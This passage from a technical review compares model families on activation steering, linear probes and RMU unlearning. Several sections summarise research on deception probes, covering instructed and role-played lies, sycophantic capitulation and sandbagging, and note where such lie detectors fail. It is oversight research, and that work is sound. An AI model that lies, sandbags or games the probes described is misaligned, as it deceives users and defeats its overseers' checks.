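SNR = ‖v‖² / ( tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋ )

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' means. The denominator adds up the variance within each group over all dimensions (Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of the diagonal). Across all dataset-layer combinations, the ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.79 after the researchers removed the average differences between layers, so the ratio helps predict which datasets will steer well. Removing the differences between datasets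 instead left correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, so the ratio also helps predict the right layer for a given dataset. The corresponding rank correlations were weaker, at 0.43 to 0.70.

In artificial activations built with a known concept direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, and almost no correlation with how much the other directions overlapped. Low separation may therefore be a sign that the vector doesn't capture the intended behaviour, either because the examples are poor or because no single direction represents that behaviour.

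These measures describe one model's activations on one set of questions, so they depend on both the model and the dataset. The same questions could produce consistent activation differences in Gemma and scattered ones in Llama. Separation could therefore explain interactions between behaviour and model as well as differences between behaviours.

### A study that found no link with separation

Bas and Novak (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, and playing a pirate or Marie Curie. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, a true correlation of 0.7 would be very unlikely to produce a result this close to zero.

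| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six, including Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviours | 38 multiple-choice datasets | 50 traits, roles and styles |
| Separation | squared gap divided by spread | gap alone |
| Success | slope of the logit difference | judge's score for written answers |
| Correlation in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | −0.045 |

The model probably does not explain the disagreement, since both pairs of researchers used Llama 3.1 8B. The measure of separation is a more likely reason. A gap that looks large may be small compared with the spread of the activations, and noise makes the gap larger when there are few examples. Bas and Novak saw the gap shrink and steering improve as they added examples. They also describe the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. A difference in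 trait scores would not measure the geometry of the activations.

The measure of success is an even bigger problem. A GPT-4.1 judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers correlated separation with this score instead of with the change from the unsteered model. An agreeable model can score highly on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. Steering strength may also have blurred the results. For most behaviours, expression of the trait peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, and a longer vector reaches that peak at a lower coefficient. Coherence averaged only 49 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, so many vectors were probably too strong.

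The null result is therefore weak evidence against the multiple-choice findings. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether separation can predict steering in ordinary writing, so that question remains open.

The type of behaviour still made a large difference within this one model. Personality traits averaged 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with a prompt, while public figures averaged 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie. That is plausible, but they steered every behaviour at layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

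### Predicting one model's results from another's

Billa proposed a way to predict steering before trying it, called the Linear Accessibility Profile. It measures whether a concept is already in the form that the model's output layer uses. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a set of prompts for the concept, each with a single token as its correct continuation, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "France".
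2. Apply the logit lens at every layer, and record the share of prompts for which the correct token comes out on top. This share is the concept's linear accessibility at that layer.
3. Choose a target answer, and compute the difference of means between prompts with that answer and the other prompts.
4. Add this vector to the other prompts at each layer, and measure how much the probability of the target answer rises.
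5. Compare the highest accessibility with the largest rise in probability across many concepts.

In symbols, accessibility at layer l is

A(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ top token of LogitLens(hₗ⁽ⁱ⁾) = tᵢ ]

where N is the number of prompts, tᵢ is the correct token for prompt i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full profile adds two measures that help to diagnose failures. One is how much better a small trained network can recover the answer, and the other is how strongly random nudges at that layer disturb the output.

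The method relies on the output layer responding almost linearly to the residual stream. Adding a vector d changes the scores by roughly the scores that d would produce by itself, so d helps only if it gives the target token a high score. This condition was not met for odd and even numbers on Gemma 2 2B, where accessibility reached 0.27 but steering raised the probability of the target by less than 0.01. The token "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens that the vector favoured.

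On a mixed collection of tasks (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies), accessibility did not significantly predict which tasks were steerable (correlation 0.18). The tasks differed in their prompts and number of possible answers. Billa then built 25 sets that were more uniform, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". For the 24 usable sets, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Within single concepts, accessibility also tracked the best layers in four families, after Billa corrected for how Mistral's tokenizer splits digits.

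The gap between 0.18 and 0.86 shows that differences in task design can hide a strong relationship when behaviours are compared. A researcher's list of varied behaviours to steer is more like the mixed collection than the uniform one.

Accessibility in one model also predicted steering in others. Measurements on Gemma 2 2B correlated with steering effects at 0.85 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.88 in Llama 3.1 8B, almost as high as the 0.90 and 0.91 from those models' own measurements. This favours the view that behaviours matter more than models. A measurement on Gemma contains no information about Qwen's layer norms or training recipe, so whatever it predicts about Qwen must come from something the two models share, such as the concept, the wording of the prompts, or similar training text.

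Much of the agreement may come from concepts that can hardly be steered in any model. In Gemma, half of the 24 sets never exceeded an accessibility of 0.1, and steering had little effect on them. Without such sets, the correlation between a model's own accessibility and steering fell to 0.52 in Gemma and 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or above in Llama and both Qwen models. In the smallest Pythia model, it was only 0.42 even with all the sets. Such sets probably also raise the correlations between models.

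They also don't reflect differences in level, as in the invented example. For "Europe" and "Asia", the largest rise in probability was 0.20 in Gemma and 0.77 in Llama. The concept ranked near the top in both models, but its effect was almost four times larger in Llama.

These tasks are also limited because every answer is one token. Steering towards a concept therefore means raising the probability of one particular word, and models trained on similar text are likely to complete simple prompts with similar words. No single word stands for honesty or refusal, and both depend more on post-training, which differs between developers. Billa did steer refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but that test used the separation of harmful and harmless prompts in place of accessibility. It also compared layers within one model, so it provides no evidence about whether one family's results predict another's.

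### Writing styles in two families

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing styles on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models. They tuned the layer and steering strength separately for each style and model, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the answers.

Six styles were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both, including rhyme, screenplays and the style of a tweet. If the two rankings were unrelated, each overlap would contain about three styles, so the behaviour matters in free text too. But part of the overlap at the top may reflect shared habits, because chat models often write formally and in bullet points without steering.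 Here too, the score measured the final text rather than how much steering changed it.

How well a style worked also clearly depended on the model. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of words that imitate sounds, such as "buzz". When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent and Llama more often left the style out. Some of these differences could be due to the tuning, which covered only two layers and used five questions per setting.

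Subbiah and colleagues then tested steering on summaries and emails instead of short questions, using a different judge. Steering towards headings and second-person narration became much weaker in both models, while steering towards the style of a tweet, one of the least effective on short questions, became much stronger in both. A ranking of behaviours by steerability may therefore hold only for the kind of task that produced it.

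## Do probes vary between models as steering does?

Probes vary little between model families on text similar to their training data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted truthfulness and sentiment probes to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and the best probes all scored between 0.96 and 0.98. On new kinds of text, probes can vary as much as steering does. In one comparison, a deception probe worked fairly well in three families but did no better than guessing in a fourth.

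These scores are AUROCs (also called AUCs). An AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher probe score than a random example without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

### Why a readable property may be hard to steer

A probe can pick up any pattern that correlates with the property, whether or not the model uses that pattern. If a prompt tells a model to lie, for example, a probe could detect traces of the instruction, but steering needs a direction that later layers respond to.

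The way a researcher fits a probe can widen this gap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by linear regression. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions, called principal components. The probe's weight on each one is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, s² is the variance of those activations, and n is the number of examples. The regularisation strength λ penalises large weights, and an unregularised probe has λ = 0.

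Suppose a model uses direction A but not direction B. A has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. B has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the target in the sample. Without regularisation, the probe gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 10, so it points almost entirely along B. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.24 for A and 0.01 for B, so it points almost entirely along A.

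Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B with probes for people's birth years. They replaced the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same part from another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to make these swaps work.

| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
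|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unregularised probe was the best at reading the year, but swapping along it had no more effect than doing nothing. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so directions 84.7° apart are nearly unrelated and directions 26.3° apart are very close. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the corresponding angles were 89.8° and 28.9°.

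Testing the probes on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unregularised probe had a higher error than the regularised one (0.38 against 0.28), but not in the small transformer, where the unregularised probe still predicted better and yet had almost no effect. Activations in Llama vary about 13 times less along the unregularised direction than along the regularised one, so the swap also changed them much less. A longer vector in the same direction might have had an effect.

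### From the best probe to the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker studied how regularisation affects probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed a series of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction avoids dimensions in which examples with the same label differ widely, which helps it separate the two groups. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the plain difference of means. The regression probes of Emneby and colleagues have the same limit if the target is a yes/no label.

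The researchers used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. To compare steering fairly, they set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

Probing worked best when λ was close to τ, the average variance per dimension among examples with the same label. Steering worked best when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The difference of means was itself a poorer probe (0.60 to 0.89). The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was, for both concepts in all three models. When the researchers repeated the test at ten depths, this held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

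Whether a probe's direction steers as well as the difference of means depends on the concept. The best probe had 21% to 64% of the difference of means' steering effect for truthfulness, and 99% to 111% for sentiment. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but most of that gain disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. If a researcher used λ = 1 in both models, λ would be about 100τ in Llama, which is within the range that steers well. In Gemma, the probe would be practically unregularised. Gemma could therefore look harder to steer only because its activations have a different scale. Standardising the activations before fitting the probe would avoid most of this problem.

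Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. They mapped steering vectors from the source model to the target. For probes, they used the reverse map to convert the target's activations into the source's activation space, where the source's probe could score them. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's native probe, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native vector's effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each).

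This suggests that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it, but the evidence is not conclusive. Probe scores near 1 can make losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79%, and they kept more than steering did in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, which may account for some of the loss in steering. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

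### Does the gap between reading and steering differ between families?

A small push raises the probability of a concept's words by approximately

σ(u) · σ(r) · corr(u, r)

according to Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. Here u is the change that the push causes in each token's logit, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation give each token a weight equal to its current probability. For the product to be large, the push must change the logits, the concept's words must already be somewhat likely, and the change must favour those words over others. A probe can be accurate without meeting any of these conditions.

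Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four model families. The steering effect fell by 84% when the first factor was low and by 95% when the second was low. A low correlation could make the vector suppress the concept it represents. At any one point in a text, the output was also sensitive to a median of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand dimensions.

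They then restricted probes to directions that the output is sensitive to. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma 2 9B, 57% in Qwen2.5 7B, 23% in Mistral 7B and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary probes therefore seem to lose much more of their steering effect in Gemma than in Llama, although a low starting point can also produce a large percentage gain. The restricted probes often did about as well as the difference of means. Steering with ordinary probe weights could thus exaggerate the differences between families.

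Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared reading a direction from activations with testing its causal effect in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and looked for a direction that separates cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept the correct one. In three models, they then removed this direction from the residual stream at every layer.

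| Model | AUROC | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction works as a probe predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are too few to establish that, and the interval for the 1.5B model includes effects as large as the 7B model's. The difference between Llama and the larger Qwen is better supported, although the intervention software made Llama repeat itself in 13% of its answers, with or without the direction.

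Other results count against a general link between probing and steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness test, the best probes were weak steering directions. In a medical test, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on that case.

### Do probes improve with size, or do models get better at lying?

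Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The abstract mentions both Llama and Qwen, but all six models listed in the methods come from the Qwen2.5 family. The results therefore show how probe accuracy varies with size and training within one family.

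One explanation is that small models are worse at producing the behaviour. When the models were asked to deceive, a judge classed 66.5% of Qwen 1.5B's arguments as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of Qwen 14B's. That would put wrong labels in the training data, but probably too few to explain the difference. If half the examples are labelled deceptive and a third of those are not, a perfect detector would still match about 83% of the labels. Boxo and colleagues also describe filtering out arguments that did not follow the instructions.

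Small models may also not know the right answer, in which case a false argument is not a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) avoids this problem by training its probe only on questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. Aamir and Bin Adil also kept only cases where the model had first answered correctly, but their direction still scored below 0.70 in every model under 7 billion parameters. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to fully explain the low scores, at least when models give in to a user's objection.

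In their experiment, the models' behaviour and the probe's performance also changed differently with model size. In the smallest Qwen model, the share of correct answers that became wrong after an objection was five times the share of wrong answers that became correct. This ratio fell steadily to 0.7 in the largest model, while the probe's AUROC stayed around 0.62 to 0.68 up to 3 billion parameters and then jumped to 0.78 at 7 billion. Some of the jump may come from wording, because the cases they compared contained different types of objection. In the larger models, many attention heads in the first layer also appeared to predict the outcome, although that layer is too early to contain a decision about whether to give in.

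Probes can work on small models. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, got a perfect AUROC on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the size at which Boxo and colleagues found nothing. A probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history. Nyoma's task was much easier, because the lies followed a long role-play instruction and the honest answers followed a short question. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found only very slightly higher AUROCs in the larger models. The poor scores in *Caught in the Act* therefore reflect the task as well as the models' size.

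### Deception probes on four families

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran the same detectors on four large models from different families, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the models had written. One detector was an ordinary probe trained on statements made under honest and dishonest instructions. Another was the difference between a model's mean activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones.

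| Average AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own probe, earlier layer | 0.682 | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.527 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.778 | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| Role-play direction, middle layer | 0.899 | 0.441 | 0.762 | 0.900 |
| Role-play direction, instructed lies only | 0.978 | 0.597 | 0.941 | 0.951 |

The first three rows average over different datasets for each model, because the benchmark does not provide every dataset for every model. The last row covers the only dataset available for all four models, and Qwen is still far behind, so the choice of datasets does not explain the gap.

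The choice of layer may explain much of the variation. Gemma's probe was close to chance at the earlier layer and the best of the four at the middle one. In Qwen, the role-play direction stayed near chance through the first 70% of the layers and then reached 0.852 on a similar average. Al Zami and colleagues chose that layer by looking at the results, so 0.852 is probably somewhat optimistic, but it suggests that Qwen's lies are readable later in the network.

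Poor role-playing was another possible cause. A judge rated only 28% of Qwen's role-play answers as fully in character, compared with 68% to 96% for the other models. Rewriting the prompts raised Qwen's share to 69%, but at the middle layer the direction still did worse than ordinary probes trained on single datasets.

Some high scores came from the wording of the lies. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama, checking only whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. When the researchers compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the ordinary probe scored 0.779 in Llama and 0.766 in Mistral, slightly above the range of scores from random directions. In a similar test, it scored within that range in Qwen (0.543) and Gemma (0.481), though the Gemma test included only 34 lies.

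Qwen does not do worse in every study. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports nearly identical AUROCs for Llama and Qwen models of the same size. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truthfulness probes carry over to flattering lies worse in chat models than in base models, with similar results for Llama and Qwen.

Probe scores can vary as much between datasets as between model families. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the information was present each time, but the original probe had learned a direction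 that did not carry over. Its scores varied by 0.27 within one model, about as much as the middle-layer probe's scores varied between families (0.29).

### A deception probe carried from Qwen to Phi-3

Nyoma also tested whether a deception probe trained on one model family works on another. Because the models' activations have different coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on these similarities transferred well between Qwen2.5 1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98.

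The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so the probe might have detected prompt length rather than lying. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, but did not control for the length of the answers. With the filler added, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, while transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

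If the probe had detected only length, the score should have fallen to about 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe still separated the two groups but now ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Similar reversals occur within a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes at some early layers were trained on simple factual statements and scored close to 0 when "not" was added to those statements, because they classed true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

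In Phi-3, the filler itself may have caused the reversal. After padding, the average distance between honest and deceptive activations was 0.35 in Phi-3 and about 0.10 in the other two models, so the filler seems to affect Phi-3 unusually strongly. Nyoma leaves the result unresolved and proposes a control based on the answer's tokens.

A reversal can also come from the structure of the data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that have no access to activations. One such classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, and it got every answer wrong. The published probes had accuracies of 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's probe may therefore have learned little more than the classifier's shortcut, so a low score is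 not good evidence that the model has no representation of truth.

Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen2.5 1.5B with the difference of means between lies and honest answers. Steering turned none of the eight honest answers into plausible false ones, and subtracting the vector from lies never restored the truth. Steering had at first seemed to work because the correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the new answers were mostly incoherent and read like fiction, with "Harmony" in place of "Mercury", for example. The fictional tone suggests that the direction may represent the role-play setting more than the decision to lie.

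## Why do unlearning settings fail to carry over to another model?

In representation misdirection (RMU), the researcher sets the strength as an absolute length, so its effect depends on how long the model's activations already are at the chosen layer. This is the best-supported reason why settings from one model may fail in another. Scaling the strength to the activations removes part of the problem, but the layers that work still differ between models, and good settings also depend on the topic.

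### The RMU loss

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with a test for it. WMDP consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls towards 25%, the level of guessing, while accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU stays where it was. Training minimises

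L = E_forget[ (1/T) Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ (1/T) Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

Here h(t) is the chosen layer's activation at token t in the model being trained, h₀(t) is the corresponding activation in the original model, and T is the number of tokens in a text. The unit vector u has random entries between 0 and 1 and stays fixed throughout training.

The first part, the forget term, pulls every token of unwanted text towards the same point, c·u, so later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about. The second part, the retain term, applies to ordinary text, usually from Wikipedia.

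The researcher has to choose three main settings:

- The layer determines where the loss applies. Training changes only this layer and the two before it.
- The coefficient c is the length of the target vector.
- The retain weight α determines how strongly training protects ordinary text.

The direction of u seems to matter less. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random direction worked as well.

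The unlearning settings were tuned separately for Zephyr 7B (a chat model built on Mistral 7B), Yi 34B and Mixtral 8x7B. The accuracies below are percentages before and after unlearning.

| | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Coefficient c | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Retain weight α | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
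| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology only | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

With its own settings, each of the three models lost roughly 80% to 90% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and only one or two points on MMLU. The damage to neighbouring subjects varied more. Zephyr and Yi fell to about chance on ordinary virology questions, while Mixtral stayed above chance. Mixtral also lost slightly less of its accuracy on the hazardous questions, so its settings may have been gentler.

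The settings differed widely between models. Mixtral's c was 46 times Zephyr's at the same layer, and Yi and Mixtral had the same c but very different retain weights. But each setting is a single choice from what may be a wide usable range, so we can't tell from the table whether Zephyr's c of 6.5 would also have made Mixtral forget.

### Why a fixed coefficient fails

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) kept c at 6.5 in Zephyr and varied the target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on the unwanted topics started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss did not converge.

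Dang and colleagues concluded that c should exceed the length (norm) of the activations on the unwanted text. The same value would then fail in a second model whose activations are longer at the chosen layer, for example because its layer norms are arranged differently. Extending the result to a second model is a reasonable inference, but the experiment only compared layers of one model.

The rule is based more on this experiment than on theory. Dang and colleagues also derived a formula for c by treating the later layers as approximately linear. The formula predicts that activations align more closely with u as c grows, and their measurements matched this prediction. But they acknowledge that it does not directly give the best value of c.

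Suppose that c = 20, and that activations have length 5 in model A and length 100 in model B, for unwanted and ordinary text alike. Assume also that they start at right angles to u. The easiest thing for training to learn is probably to add the same vector, 20u, to every token of unwanted text. The cosine similarity between the result and u is then

- in model A, 20 / √(5² + 20²) = 0.97
- in model B, 20 / √(100² + 20²) = 0.20

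Almost nothing is left of the original direction in model A, but the direction has barely changed in model B. The next RMSNorm removes differences in length, so later layers in model B receive nearly the same input as before. To reach the target, model B's three trainable layers would have to cancel a different vector of length 100 for every token. The loss permits this, but it is much harder to learn than adding a constant.

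The retain weight α doesn't carry over either. If training shifts the activations on ordinary text by 10% of their length, the retain term is 0.5² = 0.25 in model A and 10² = 100 in model B, which is 400 times larger. The forget term starts at 5² + 20² = 425 in A and 100² + 20² = 10,400 in B, which is only about 24 times larger. The same α therefore protects ordinary text about 16 times more strongly in model B, relative to the forget term.

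### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

c(x) = β · ‖h₀(x)‖

where h₀(x) is the original model's activation on the unwanted text x. With β = 5, the target is 25u in model A and 500u in model B. Adding the target gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 with u in both. The forget and retain terms are now both 400 times larger in model B, so α has the same relative effect in both models too.

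The researcher still has to choose β, α and the layer. Dang and colleagues tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and acknowledge that the tuning problem is only partly solved. But one value of β can work for every layer, while the original method needs a new search for c at each one. At layer 7 in Zephyr, Adaptive RMU reduced the WMDP biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but its MMLU score was 1.8 points lower.

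They then applied Adaptive RMU to three more models. Each cell gives accuracy on WMDP biology, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Layer | Yi 6B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
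| 13 | 26.0 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 |

Unlearning at layer 7 worked in all three models and lowered their MMLU scores by 2 to 3.5 points. One set of relative settings can therefore carry over between families, at least when the models have the same number of layers, as these do. At other layers, the results differed greatly between models. At layer 11, unlearning removed little of the intended knowledge from Llama but almost all of it from Yi and Mistral, whose MMLU scores fell by 12 and 24 points. Activation length alone cannot explain this difference, because the target was already scaled to it.

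One possible reason is that models differ in how strongly their later layers react to a disturbance. Dang and colleagues added the same noise to the activations of Zephyr, Llama 3 and Mistral and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. The effect shrank with depth and differed between the models, so two models may need different values of β even at the same layer.

Some of the variation is probably noise. In Yi, unlearning failed at layer 8 but worked at layers 7 and 9, which is hard to explain by a smooth change through the network. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and a different random u might give a different result. The results for these three models also cover only Adaptive RMU, so they don't show how much worse a fixed c would have been.

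### Coefficients from 0.161 to 1,000

Tuned coefficients can differ for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) wanted to stop models from reproducing specific email addresses memorised in pretraining and invented social security numbers that the researchers had trained into the models. They compared their method with others, including RMU, which they adapted to target single tokens. They tuned RMU separately for each model and dataset, always with layer 7 as the target.

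| | Llama 3 8B, numbers | Llama 3 8B, emails | GPT-J, numbers | GPT-J, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient c | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.161 |
| Retain weight α | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 329 |
| RMU's score | 16.4 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| REVS's score | 89.6 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 80.7 |

The score runs from 0 to 100. It is high only if the private data disappear and the model can still reproduce other memorised data of the same kind.

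Moving from Llama to GPT-J raised the chosen c by a factor of 1,000 on the number dataset but lowered it by a factor of about 6,200 on the email dataset. Activation length is an unlikely explanation, because one model's activations at one layer would have to differ in length about a thousandfold between two kinds of text.

More likely, RMU did badly at every setting, so the search found little difference between them. Ashuach and colleagues also tuned on a single random split of the data, and two of the chosen values, 0.161 and 329, are not among the search values they list. The coefficients are therefore poor evidence of which settings suit Llama or GPT-J. RMU's low scores are more informative, because they persisted in both models after tuning. The method itself may be unsuitable for this kind of task.

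### New topics and larger coefficients

Settings can also fail on a new topic in the same model. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr, with the settings they had used to remove the hazardous topics in WMDP. At layer 7, accuracy on the three subjects fell to between 24% and 27%, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. Removing the hazardous topics had lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3.1 points.

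The choice of ordinary text also affects unlearning. When biology and computing texts replaced Wikipedia in the retain term, accuracy on WMDP biology was 62.6% after unlearning at layer 7, almost as high as before. These texts shared many words with the unwanted ones, so the two parts of the loss probably worked against each other. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same ordinary and unwanted texts for each model.

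Setting c high enough to work on any model, instead of tuning it for each one, can harm general performance. In Zephyr, larger values of c removed more of the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU scores substantially.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found another side effect that ordinary MMLU scores don't show. They replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with the name of a virus common in the unwanted texts. On these questions, Zephyr's accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's after RMU and 30% lower after Adaptive RMU. The loss grew as c or β increased. Two models with equal WMDP and MMLU scores could therefore differ in how well they handle harmless questions that mention an unwanted term.

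A low WMDP score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Dang and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that current methods hide knowledge without erasing it, and Li and colleagues had already found that RMU's effect does not always last. Comparisons of forgetting across families therefore measure test performance, which may not reflect the knowledge the models still contain.

### How few studies compare model families

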